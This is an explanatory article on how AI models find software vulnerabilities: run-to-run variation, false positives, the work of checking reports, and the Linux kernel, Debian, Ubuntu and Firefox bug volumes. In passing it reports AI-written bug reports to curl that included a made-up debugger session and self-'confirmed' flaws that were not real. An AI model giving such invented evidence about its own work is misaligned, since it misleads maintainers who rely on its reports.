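*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, reports a similar pattern for JavaScript. Researchers ran each model five times on the same code and compared its findings with those of Snyk's scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched Snyk's, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the 161 that did not match. Half of the unmatched findings appeared just once. Bugs that a conventional scanner can also detect are probably easier for a model to find, which would help explain why the models found them so consistently. The unmatched findings could be harder bugs or mistakes.

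Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, checked their findings more thoroughly. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on a production program whose vulnerabilities were not public. After review, they counted 265 distinct security flaws. On average, a single run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs, depending on the model. The best model found 60% of the 265 in its two runs, and 14% were found by only one of the 24 combinations. The program, which passes requests to AI services, is written in TypeScript, so most of its flaws were not the memory errors that fuzzers look for.

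Microsoft's Windows kernel is closer to the programs in the earlier cases. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 compiled parts of it, without source code. For each bug, the agents had to supply a program that crashed the kernel. Across three runs of GPT-6 Sol with the same tools, the highest and lowest totals differed by at most 21% of the average.

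The bugs themselves varied much more from run to run. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-6 Sol 11 times in all, with five sets of tools, and compared the results with a separate test of seven models. The repeated runs found 76 bugs that the seven-model test had missed and that still crashed a Windows version released nine months later. Of these, 58 appeared in only one run. The different tools may explain some of this variation.

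A model can evidently read faulty code without finding the bug. In the seven-model test, the models made 110 findings that still worked on the newer version. For 77 of them, another model had already looked at the same function but never reported a bug there.

### Searches that found nothing

Researchers usually write about a bug only after a run has found it, so published hit rates tend to be too high. If a program had 1,000 hidden bugs, each with a 0.1% chance of being found in any one run, 100 runs would find about 95 of them, nearly all exactly once. Anyone who wrote about a bug found once would report a success rate of 1 in 100, ten times the true rate.

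The ksmbd logoff bug could be a case like this, since Heelan learned of it from o3's reports. The Kerberos bug is less affected because he had found it himself before testing the model. But he had several bugs of his own to choose from and published hit rates for only one.

Failed searches are harder to count because people seldom publish them, and Google did not publish any for SQLite. One solution is to search an old version of a program and compare the results with the bugs developers have fixed since.

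Wu and colleagues scanned one version of Pillow ten times. It contained 21 vulnerabilities that became public later, but only five were among the candidates that reached the model. A typical scan reported one of the five, and the ten scans together reported four. Repeated scans could not find the other 16, because the system had missed or discarded them before passing any code to the model.

The test on wolfSSL, an encryption library written in C, compared several scanning systems on 64 vulnerabilities that became public after the release of the version they scanned. The best set-up identified the right function for 33 of them, and all the systems together did so for 43. In the Windows study, the seven models found 58 (25%) of the 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed in the nine months after the tested version came out.

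These tests are a much better guide to models' failures than individual success stories are, but they are incomplete. The list of later fixes contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, so the tests don't count bugs that both people and models keep missing.

### Longer inputs, larger budgets and newer models

o3's hit rate on the Kerberos bug fell from 8% to 1% when Heelan increased the input from about 27,000 tokens to 100,000. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3% of the time, so the effect of input length is better supported than the difference between o3 and Sonnet 3.7. If both rates are accurate, a 90% chance of finding the bug requires about 760,000 tokens of input with the shorter prompt and 23 million with the longer one. The real saving would be smaller, because a scan with short prompts has to repeat its runs for every command in ksmbd.

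Even relevant information can reduce the number of flaws a model finds when it is added to a prompt. Galea Curmi and Wilde took an already detailed prompt and added a map of how the program's functions call one another. With the map, the smallest of the four models they tested found 25.5 confirmed flaws per run, up from 21. The other three found fewer, and GLM-5.1 dropped from 71.5 to 42. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

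Giving an agent more time or money produces very uneven gains. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 13.9% of tasks within 30 minutes, 23.2% within an hour and 34.1% within 90 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped improving after half an hour, and went from 9.6% to 10.6%. Kim and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they let each model write up to three million tokens for each part of Windows:

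| Model | New bugs in first million tokens | In second million | In third million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 |

Grok kept submitting reports at the end, but nearly all were duplicates or invalid. The researchers ran each model only once on each part of Windows, so GPT-6 Sol's late recovery may be partly luck.

A larger budget barely helps find some kinds of bug. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) covers business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in a program's rules, such as who may do what. Researchers raised the usual limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt on ten tasks, but seven tasks remained unsolved. Five of the eight successful attempts finished within the usual limits.

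High spending can also be a sign that an agent is making little progress. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) ran the same DeepSeek model in different scaffolds on ten CyberGym tasks. The model caused a crash in all ten tasks with one scaffold, for a total of $8.58, and in five with another, for $49.34. The more expensive scaffold discarded parts of the agent's history, which may have forced it to repeat work. Lu and Chen ran each task only once with each scaffold, so the exact gap is uncertain.

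A newer model can help more than extra runs. With the same limits of 90 minutes and $10, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex completed 20.7% of Shi and colleagues' tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 65.9%. The researchers expanded the set of tasks between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact. In SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 solved 72 of 137 Linux bugs and GPT-5.5 solved 106.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite when each decision was small. One scan of Pillow with GPT-5 mini cost about $161 and reported 78% of the locations that GPT-5.5 reported for about $900. Ten scans with GPT-5 mini reported at least 97% of those locations. Their system had already chosen the places to examine and the type of bug to look for, which leaves a stronger model less room to do better. The comparison counts suspected bugs, so it may include mistakes that both models make.

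### More runs and more fuzzing time

Fuzzing also brings diminishing returns. *SDLLMFuzz* (2026) reports that doubling the fuzzing time from 24 to 48 hours typically produced only 5–10% more bugs, and that traditional fuzzers tended to level off. By comparison, doubling the number of Pillow scans from five to ten produced about 17% more locations. In the Windows study, raising the budget from two million to three million tokens added 59% to GPT-6 Sol's total and 4% to Grok's.

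These percentages don't establish that model runs scale better than fuzzing. The fuzzing figures count bugs that the fuzzers triggered, while the Pillow figures count suspected bugs. The studies also used different programs, and none ran both methods on the same program and tracked the finds as spending rose. A program that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years is much further along its curve than one fuzzed for a day.

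A fuzzer saves its useful inputs and builds on them, but independent model runs start from nothing, so part of their effort goes to finding the same bugs again. A single long run avoids some of this repetition because the agent can track what it has already reported, but it may keep pursuing an unproductive idea.

*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025) describes a system that used both methods in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Its model-based strategies produced nearly all the inputs that triggered vulnerabilities, while the fuzzer libFuzzer produced one or two. The developers limited libFuzzer to at most half of the competition time and most model-based searches to an hour, and they did not report how the number of finds grew over time. The result is evidence that the models were more productive under those limits, but it does not show whether they would have remained so with more time.

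## False reports and the work of checking them

A language model can end any run with a convincing report of a bug that does not exist, whereas a fuzzing run that finds nothing creates no extra work. More model runs therefore produce more false positives as well as more real finds, and someone has to tell them apart.

### The cost of reading

In Heelan's test on the Kerberos bug, 100 runs of o3 produced 8 correct reports and 28 false ones, a precision of 22%. If an expert took 30 minutes to judge each report, the least time curl's reviewers spent, checking all 36 would take 18 hours, or two and a quarter hours for each correct report.

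The average reading time per correct report is the time per report divided by the precision, which is the share of reports that are correct. If each report takes 30 minutes to read, Heelan's larger experiment, with about 50 false reports for every true one, would require more than 25 hours of reading per correct report. Outside reviewers have confirmed 94% of candidates in Anthropic's open-source scans, and at that precision it would take 32 minutes.

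All eight of o3's correct reports described the same bug. An expert who read the 36 reports in random order and stopped at the first correct one would read about four on average, taking two hours. But an expert searching unfamiliar code doesn't know whether any of the reports are correct, and so doesn't know when to stop.

Ten times as many runs would produce about 80 correct reports of the same bug and 280 false ones, which would take 180 hours to read. The precision would still be 22%. Since repeated runs find fewer new bugs over time, each new bug takes more reading than the last, even if the model's error rate stays constant.

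Reviewers can save time by reading only the reports that appear in several runs. Snyk's JavaScript tests give this some support. But the Windows kernel study repeated its runs to find more bugs, and this rule would have discarded most of the extra ones.

### Checks that a machine can make

It is usually better to run the program and have the scaffold check for a crash, as Naptime did, than to rely on the model's output. A model can invent a crash, as in the report to curl that included a made-up debugger session.

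Many bugs don't cause a crash. For these, the agent can write a test that shows the program doing something wrong, such as sending a request under the wrong identity, but someone must first decide what the correct behaviour is. If the agent has the program's rules wrong, it can write a test that runs without error but demonstrates behaviour the developers intended.

A working exploit, which OpenAI required for each of its 948 kernel flaws, proves more but is harder to produce.

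A second model can judge claims that are hard to test, but its usefulness depends on what share of the candidates are real. Suppose it keeps 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. From o3's 36 reports, it would keep about seven true and three false. Slice's search for the same bug began with 1,722 candidates. If only one of those was real, the model would probably keep it, along with about 172 false ones. Slice narrowed its candidates to a single report by applying several filters in a row.

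A judge model may also repeat the first model's mistakes. A model that checks its own work has the same problem, as the "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos report on curl showed.

Finally, software can merge reports that seem to describe the same bug, for example because they name the same function or crash on the same line. Each of these methods makes errors in both directions:

| Check | What it wrongly accepts | What it wrongly rejects |
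|---|---|---|
| Crash under a sanitizer | A crash that only an administrator can cause, or one that occurs because the harness passes values the real program never would | Logic errors and flaws like Copy Fail, which broke no memory rule; races that need rare timing; bugs in drivers for hardware the tester lacks |
| Reproducing test | Intended behaviour that the model mistook for an error | Real bugs whose conditions the agent could not set up |
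| Working exploit | An exploit that succeeds through a different flaw, as 20 of 200 did in one of OpenAI's early runs | Real flaws that the agent could not exploit in the time available |
| Second model | A flaw that depends on the same misreading of the code | Subtle bugs, such as the one in OpenBSD code that Qwen3 called robust |
| Merging of duplicates | One mistake described in two different ways | A separate bug in the same lines, such as the race that remained after Heelan's first Kerberos patch |

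A stricter check saves developers time but filters out more real bugs. A project with few volunteers may reasonably want to see only reports with a working test. A company auditing its own product can spend time on some unconfirmed reports as well, and has good reason to if it suspects races or logic errors.

A bug can pass these checks and still be unimportant. Mythos Preview had rated as critical eight of the flaws from its open-source scan that had CVEs by May 2026, but Help Net Security reports that only one kept that rating after review. A flaw in the storage server MinIO dropped from critical to medium because an attacker would already need the system's main administrative credential and could then only read data, limits that a crash test could not have revealed.

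### Duplicates on the kernel's security list

Even when most reports are true, people still have to sort them, fix the bugs and release the fixes. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has confirmed some vulnerabilities by hand but not yet sent them to developers, because neither its own staff nor its partners have the capacity to review them. In a July survey of more than 80 US security leaders, 37% said the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain was finding more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to put their next spending into more scanning.

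The Linux kernel's security team, which receives reports on a private mailing list, had the same problem on a larger scale. According to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026), maintainers say the team now gets between five and ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years ago. If each takes half an hour to read, that is 18 to 35 hours a week, compared with an hour and a half at most before.

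On 17 May 2026, Torvalds wrote that AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable", in a message that GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026) quotes. His main complaint was "enormous duplication" rather than wrong reports, because researchers were running the same tools on the same code and finding the same bugs. A duplicate can be correct in every detail and pass every automatic check, but somebody still has to read it and recognise the bug. A private list makes duplication worse because researchers cannot see what others have sent. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* quotes Torvalds as calling private handling of such bugs "a waste of time for everybody involved".

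### New rules for AI-found bugs

The rules for reporting kernel bugs were already changing. In late April, Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, proposed in *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026) that people stop copying the security team on every report, because the team was getting far more mail than it needed from automated reports. In early May, he added a section on AI tools. He explained that unverified reports wasted maintainers' time with speculation about possible attacks, while reports whose senders had checked both the bug and a fix were usually good enough. The new rules became part of Linux 7.1 that month.

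The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page, as archived in September, reserves the private list for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users. It says that most reports the security team receives are ordinary bugs that the reporters have misclassified. Many others describe bugs that developers have already fixed, so a report must name the exact kernel version. It must also describe the problem and the conditions that trigger it, in plain text and without padding. The rules now also require AI assistants to read the kernel's threat model, which describes what counts as an attack, before they prepare a report.

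The security team requires anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at nearly the same time, often on the same day. The reporter should describe the bug openly but keep the test program private until a maintainer asks for it.

This reduces duplication, but someone with a similar model may be able to write the test program from the description before there is a fix. The rule is sensible if attackers are likely to find the same bugs anyway. The documentation gives no figures on how often different researchers have found the same bug, though there are individual cases, such as the packet scheduler bug that Zeng and Jia Jie both found.

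Two other rules sacrifice some accuracy to save time. The documentation states that a bug nobody can reproduce is not exploitable and therefore not a security bug. This is a practical way to dismiss invented reports, but it is not always true. Jia Jie's program at first needed more than 15 minutes to trigger the packet scheduler race, so a maintainer who ran a less careful test for five minutes could have concluded that there was no bug.

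The documentation also warns that if only one person maintains a file and nobody has changed it for over a year, the file probably has almost no users, and a report may not be worth a maintainer's time. This will usually be right for drivers for very old hardware. It can be wrong for software like DjVuLibre, a library that handled a nearly forgotten format but was installed on millions of machines.

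TechSpot reports that kernel developers also removed a batch of old drivers this year, along with all the code for ISDN, an early digital telephone standard. That code had accounted for dozens of CVEs.

### Who should write the patch?

Torvalds told people who find bugs with AI to "create a patch too" and to add something of their own to the AI's work, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). In their documentation, the kernel's developers ask for a tested fix and argue that even a wrong one makes the bug easier to understand. They also note that many AI tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. FFmpeg's developers likewise complained about Google's reports without fixes and thanked Anthropic for its patches.

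SQLite's developers don't accept code from AI agents, so they write fixes themselves. This takes longer, but it means someone who knows the program has thought each fix through.

Even when contributors supply patches, as Torvalds asked, someone must review them. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, handled 648 patches for version 7.3. He estimated that between a third and a half were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications prompted by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

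A patch used to be a useful sign that the person reporting a bug understood it, because writing one took effort. A model can now draft a patch for almost any report, true or false. One of the mistaken reports that Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent to curl included a patch that would have introduced the flaw the report described.

The evidence on the quality of AI-written patches is mixed. GPT-5.4 completed about two-thirds of the tasks in Shi and colleagues' benchmark, which included writing a working patch. The models in 1Password's study did much worse on harder vulnerabilities, where a patch had to close every known route to the flaw. Models that can write patches that pass a test evidently can still do badly when someone checks for other routes to the flaw. Neither study measured how often kernel developers have to correct an AI-written patch after accepting it.

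Human patches for these bugs were often faulty too. Heelan's first Kerberos fix left a race condition, the GhostLock fix caused a new crash, and the NFS fix made the server send malformed replies. It would be unfair to expect AI patches to be perfect. But a person who writes a bad patch usually has to answer questions about it, which is harder for someone who has only forwarded a model's work. Under the kernel's rules, maintainers may drop a report if its sender cannot discuss it.

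The two projects may handle patches more similarly than it seems, since kernel maintainers also require review before accepting one. They differ mainly on who writes the final code. SQLite is small enough for its developers to rewrite every fix, but that would be hard for the kernel, which is more than 200 times as large and whose maintainers already say they cannot keep up.

### 1,313 flaws in one update

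From version 6.9 to 6.19, each Linux release contained fixes for about 500 CVEs, according to figures Kroah-Hartman published in August. The number rose to around 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2. TechSpot expects it could exceed 2,000 with version 7.3.

These totals are a poor measure of danger. The kernel project has issued its own CVEs since 2024, and Pixel Magazine's *Debian 13 soma 1.313 falhas no kernel e obriga a atualizar já* (2026) explains that a bug gets one automatically once its fix enters a stable version of the kernel. The developers do this because a bug that looks harmless when they fix it may later turn out to be exploitable. Under such a policy, many of the 36 reports that curl's team classed as ordinary bugs in November would probably have received CVEs.

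The policy was already in force while the number stayed near 500, so it doesn't explain the recent rise. Developers are fixing more bugs, and AI tools are finding most of them. TechSpot describes the vast majority of the kernel's CVEs as low-priority or confined to obsolete drivers and features.

Individual updates vary even more. In early August, a kernel update for Debian 13, a widely used Linux distribution, fixed 68 vulnerabilities. Slashdot covered it as remarkable in *Massive Debian 13 Linux Kernel Security Update Patches 68 Vulnerabilities*. Later that month, Debian's *DSA-6477-1* listed only 13. The advisory published on 29 September listed 1,313.

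Some of the identifiers in the September list date from 2024 and 2025, according to مصدر إكس's *Debian تُصدّر تحديث أمني ضخم*, and the site knew of no attacks using any of the flaws. Pixel Magazine adds that a few entries picked at random also affected older kernels. The list was therefore not a count of new mistakes, and its length does not mean the kernel became a hundred times more dangerous in a month. Pixel Magazine considers AI tools a likely source of many of the reports but does not say how many.

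Someone with one computer installs one update and restarts, whether the package contains 1,313 fixes or 13. An organisation that has to record how it dealt with each CVE has a hundred times as many entries to process for the larger package. The people who prepare the updates also have more to do. In September 2026, the team that maintains an older version of Debian had 20 paid contributors and issued 41 advisories covering 1,854 CVEs (Ruano Rincón, 2026, *Monthly report about Debian Long Term Support, September 2026*).

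### Ubuntu's weekly kernels

From August 2023, Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, released regular kernel updates every four weeks and urgent security fixes every two. In September 2026 it announced that it would replace both schedules with overlapping two-week cycles, one starting each week, so that a kernel comes out every week. Canonical's *Accelerating delivery of CVE fixes with a new Kernel release strategy* attributes the change to AI-driven growth in CVEs.

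According to *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (Pogorelec, 2026), Canonical copies the kernel source on a fixed date in each release cycle. It spends the first week building the kernels and checking that they start, and the second testing them on a range of certified hardware. A fix therefore takes two weeks to reach users if it just makes the cutoff, or three if it just misses it.

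Administrators who can't wait may install the kernels after the first week, before Canonical has finished testing them. They get the fixes sooner but risk one of them breaking something. Canonical also aims to publish a temporary workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public, if a safe one exists.

A faster schedule helps only once someone recognises that a fix is urgent. Kernel developers merged the fix for Copy Fail on 1 April 2026, and Theori announced the flaw on 29 April. Canonical then brought its next security cycle forward to 3 May, according to its *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). By then the fix had been public for more than a month. Kroah-Hartman had put known bug fixes going into the kernel at about 30 a day, so Copy Fail's was one of roughly 900 that month. Few people outside the group that handled the report would have had reason to notice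 it among the others.

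## What fuzzing and audits left behind

Some of the kernel bugs that developers fixed in 2026 had survived 15 years or more of fuzzing and code review. Earlier testing missed bugs in the kernel and other mature programs for five main reasons:

| Why testing missed the bug | Example | Could a better fuzzer have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness left the code out | ksmbd's Kerberos bug, in login code that Doyensec's fuzzer skipped | Yes, with a harness that could log in |
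| The bug needs an exact value | FFmpeg's slice number 65,535 | Probably, if it deliberately tried counts near the limit of a 16-bit number |
| The bug depends on timing between threads | ksmbd's logoff bug | Sometimes, if it also controlled the order in which threads ran |
| The bug causes no crash | curl's reuse of a connection opened with a different certificate | Only if someone added a check for the correct behaviour |
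| The code was too new | Big Sleep's first SQLite bug | Yes, if it understood SQL and the build included the extension |

These reasons often combine. The SQLite bug was new, but OSS-Fuzz also built SQLite without the extension that contained it.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) briefly describes 12 bugs that AI models found in the Firefox web browser. One occurs when a table on a web page has more than 65,535 rows, which overflows a 16-bit number. The test that triggers it is very short, yet fuzzers had missed the bug for years. Another is a race condition, which the model's test prolongs by giving one loop thousands of items to copy.

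A third bug let a Firefox process that displays web pages send any image to the more privileged main process for decoding. Firefox separates these processes so that an attacker who takes over a web page process can't easily take over the main one. Sending an image causes no crash for a fuzzer to detect, so the model had to work out which data the main process should trust.

A 15-year-old bug in the code for the `<legend>` element is hard to place in the table. Triggering it requires several unusual conditions in distant parts of the browser at the same time. If four independent conditions each held for one input in a thousand, all four would hold for one in a trillion. A fuzzer running 500 million inputs a day would take about five and a half years, on average, to produce such an input. Coverage feedback would shorten the search if each condition led to new code on its own, but it would help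 little if no new code ran until all four held.

AI tools also find bugs that ordinary fuzzing could catch. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox and about 90 lesser bugs. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover 22 Firefox vulnerabilities*, some of the 90 were failed assertions, which fuzzers often find, and others were logic errors that Mozilla's fuzzers had missed.

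Logic errors are the hardest of the five groups for a fuzzer. Better inputs don't help if no assertion covers the rule that the program breaks. Before a fuzzer can look for violations, someone has to write the rule down, for example that curl may reuse a connection only for requests with the same certificate.

### What a long clean record shows

A fuzzer's clean record gives a rough upper limit on how likely an input is to trigger a remaining bug. Suppose each input has probability *p* of triggering a particular bug. As with repeated model runs, the probability that *N* inputs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. So if none of *N* inputs triggers the bug, *p* is probably below 3/*N*.

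SQLite's own fuzzer runs at least 500 million cases a day, or about 180 billion a year. If it found no bugs for a year, the developers could be fairly confident that any bug it can detect has at most about a 1 in 60 billion chance of being triggered by a given input.

That is a strong result, but it applies only to that fuzzer, harness and version of the code. It doesn't cover code the harness leaves out, or logic errors, which the fuzzer might trigger with every tenth input without detecting them.

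The limit also applies to the chance of triggering a bug, not to the number of bugs. A program could contain a million bugs, each with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of being triggered by any one input. Each input would then have a one-in-a-trillion chance of triggering at least one of them, so 180 billion inputs would probably miss them all. These calculations treat inputs as independent random draws, but coverage-guided fuzzers build on earlier inputs, so the true limit is hard to work out.

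Audits don't give even a rough figure of this kind, because nobody can count how many chances a reviewer had to notice a bug. Ten audits may also reveal little more than one if every reviewer makes the same assumption. For example, the comment in OpenBSD's code that a pointer was "not NULL" could have misled every reviewer who read it.

When attackers relied on fuzzing and reading code by hand, a project's clean record under those methods was reasonable evidence that attackers would find few bugs. That record is much weaker evidence that an attacker with a language model will find few.

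### Why each new bug costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the number of bugs found grows as a fuzzer gets more computing power. They ran two fuzzers, libFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs, but finding linearly more new bugs in a fixed time takes exponentially more machines.

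In Böhme and Falk's example, Google fuzzes on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By Böhme and Falk's rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most another five. If each of Google's five bugs took the same proportional increase in machines, each required about two and a half times as many as the one before.

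This happens because some bugs are far harder to find than others. A bug that each input has probability *p* of triggering takes a fuzzer about 1/*p* inputs to find, on average. Suppose the easiest bug has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and each later bug is half as likely as the one before. Each bug then takes about twice as many inputs as the last, so the tenth takes about 512,000 and the twentieth about 524 million.

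If a random input has probability *pᵢ* of finding bug *i*, the expected number of bugs found after *n* random inputs is the sum of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)^*n* over all bugs. Böhme and Falk simulated this formula with 1,000 bugs whose probabilities followed a pattern like the one above, and the total rose by about the same amount each time *n* doubled. The increase per doubling does not stay roughly constant if all bugs are equally hard to find, or if only one is left.

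Böhme and Falk only simulated thousands of machines, by treating a long run on one machine as a short run on many. This assumes that machines share useful inputs instantly and without overhead. In a smaller test, 32 fuzzers that did not share inputs gained little from coverage feedback.

They also deleted the starting inputs that the OSS-Fuzz projects supplied, because those inputs were often so good that a fuzzer soon stopped reaching anything new. The measurements therefore come from fuzzing that started almost from nothing. But how soon fuzzers stalled with the supplied inputs suggests that ordinary fuzzing had little left to reach.

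Coverage growth can also speed up unexpectedly. When Böhme and Falk fuzzed the library libxml2 for three months, coverage grew slowly at first, then faster. Anyone who had stopped during the slow phase would have underestimated how much code the same fuzzer could still reach.

Several security researchers who commented on the paper concluded that improving a fuzzer helps more than adding machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, because better mutations and feedback can make it orders of magnitude easier to find. A language model changes the difficulty even more. A bug that one fuzzer input in a trillion would trigger might turn up in one of 50 model runs, because the model can read the condition in the source code.

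The exponential rule therefore applies to one method at a time. Repeated model runs may follow a similar rule, since some bugs turn up in far fewer runs than others, but nobody has measured this over a range as wide as Böhme and Falk's.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

In his 2005 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla asked whether looking for vulnerabilities is worthwhile. A fix protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. It also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers the many users who install fixes late. Finding flaws is therefore most clearly worthwhile if it noticeably reduces the number left, or if attackers would soon have found the same ones. Rescorla examined public vulnerability records for several operating systems and found no clear evidence that discoveries became rarer as the systems aged.

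*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 paper by Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, reached a more hopeful result. It traced the reported vulnerabilities in 15 versions of OpenBSD back to the code that caused them, to separate old flaws from ones that arrived with new code. Of the flaws reported over seven and a half years, 62% had been present at the start. Reports of these original flaws became less frequent, and the decline was statistically significant but slow. The median original flaw lasted at least 2.6 years from the start of the study.

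Such a decline can reveal little about harder bugs. The SACK bug that Anthropic reported in 2026 had been in OpenBSD for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied, but it was not in their data because nobody had reported it. Their study showed that the flaws people could find at the time were running out, but it could not show how many flaws a different method could find 20 years later.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often separate parties find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, used data on more than 200 exploits for flaws that their owners had kept secret. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such flaws within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL and found that 15–20%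 had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

The difference is probably due largely to the data. The flaws RAND studied came from people who had reason to look for ones others would miss, and RAND could not see whether another secretive group had also found them. Herr and colleagues used developers' records, where duplicate reports are easier to see.

Rescorla argued that finding flaws is less useful when rediscovery is rare, because a fix then usually removes a flaw that no attacker was about to find. AI tools seem to have made rediscovery more common, and the kernel's security team now assumes that several people will find an AI-discovered bug at nearly the same time. Leaving such a bug alone is much riskier than leaving one that only a single expert could find.

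But AI has also made publishing a fix more dangerous. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so fixes become visible before users receive them. The model used these fixes to attack six recent Firefox releases, and could do so with about $1,000 of computing. Someone with such a model doesn't need to find the flaw themselves. The benefit of finding flaws now depends more on how quickly fixes reach users.

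### Estimating how many flaws remain

Overlap between two searches can also give an estimate of the total number of bugs. Suppose one team finds 100 bugs, another independently finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. A quarter of the second team's finds were already on the first team's list, which suggests that the first team had found about a quarter of all the bugs. The total would then be about 400:

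100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

The two teams found 160 different bugs between them, so about 240 would remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is right on average only if every bug is equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs. Each search has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 easy bugs and a 2% chance of finding each of 900 hard ones. A search finds about 98 bugs, and about 64 of them, nearly all easy, also turn up in a second search. The formula then gives a total of about 149, which leaves out most of the hard bugs.

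The formula can be checked against SEC-bench Pro, the benchmark of known bugs. GPT-5.5 solved 46 of its Firefox bugs and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 29, with 20 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 67, but the real total was 104. The models' similar training and identical hints about where to look may have increased the overlap.

The formula can also give a total that is far too high if two teams divide a program between them, because they will find few of the same bugs. The same can happen if developers fix the first team's bugs before the second team starts, because the second team cannot find them again.

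High overlap between reports could therefore mean that few bugs are left, or that many people are using the same tools, which can all reach the same limited set of bugs. OpenAI found 948 flaws after months of duplicate reports on the kernel's security list, which makes the second explanation more likely for the kernel.

### Firefox under one model after another

Firefox is a better test than most programs of whether repeated searches deplete vulnerabilities, because several models searched it in turn and Mozilla published unusually detailed figures. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that 14 were high-severity. According to Anthropic, 22 was more than the number of Firefox vulnerabilities reported from all sources in any month of 2025.

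Mozilla then built its own system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Like Anthropic's scaffold, the system gave each agent a single file to search and had it build a test case for any bug it found. Mozilla started with Opus 4.6 and later switched to an early version of Mythos Preview, which found 271 bugs that developers fixed in Firefox 150 in April. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

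Mozilla usually gives a bug a high rating when a sanitizer reports a serious memory error that normal browsing could trigger. It assumes that somebody could exploit the error with enough effort, so a high rating doesn't mean that it had a working exploit. Many of the bugs would be useful to an attacker only in combination with others.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (The Hacker News, 2026). *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) dates these finds to the months since April. OpenAI did not announce the model until November, so earlier versions may have found some of the flaws.

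The searches were too different for the drop from 271 flaws to 81 to show that flaws were running out. The published figures don't show how much code OpenAI's model searched or how many attempts it made. Mozilla had also warned in May that its own search was incomplete and still focused on selected files and functions. Some of the 81 flaws could have been in code that Mythos Preview had never examined.

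Monthly totals have similar problems:

| Period | Security fixes in Firefox | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical month of 2025 | 20–30 | Bugs |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month | Bugs |
| April 2026 | 423 | Bugs |
| October 2026, versions 158 and 159 | 244 | Published vulnerabilities |

Of the 423 bugs Mozilla fixed in April, outsiders reported 41, Mozilla's AI system found about 345, and its other methods, such as fuzzing, found about 37. Those 37 alone exceed the usual monthly total for 2025, so the older methods were still finding bugs. The count may be high because Mozilla put more effort into those methods or fixed a backlog at the same time.

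The October total combines the 77 flaws fixed in Firefox 158, from eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), and the 167 fixed in Firefox 159, from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). It excludes smaller updates released between them. A release at the end of September fixed 76 flaws, according to Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026).

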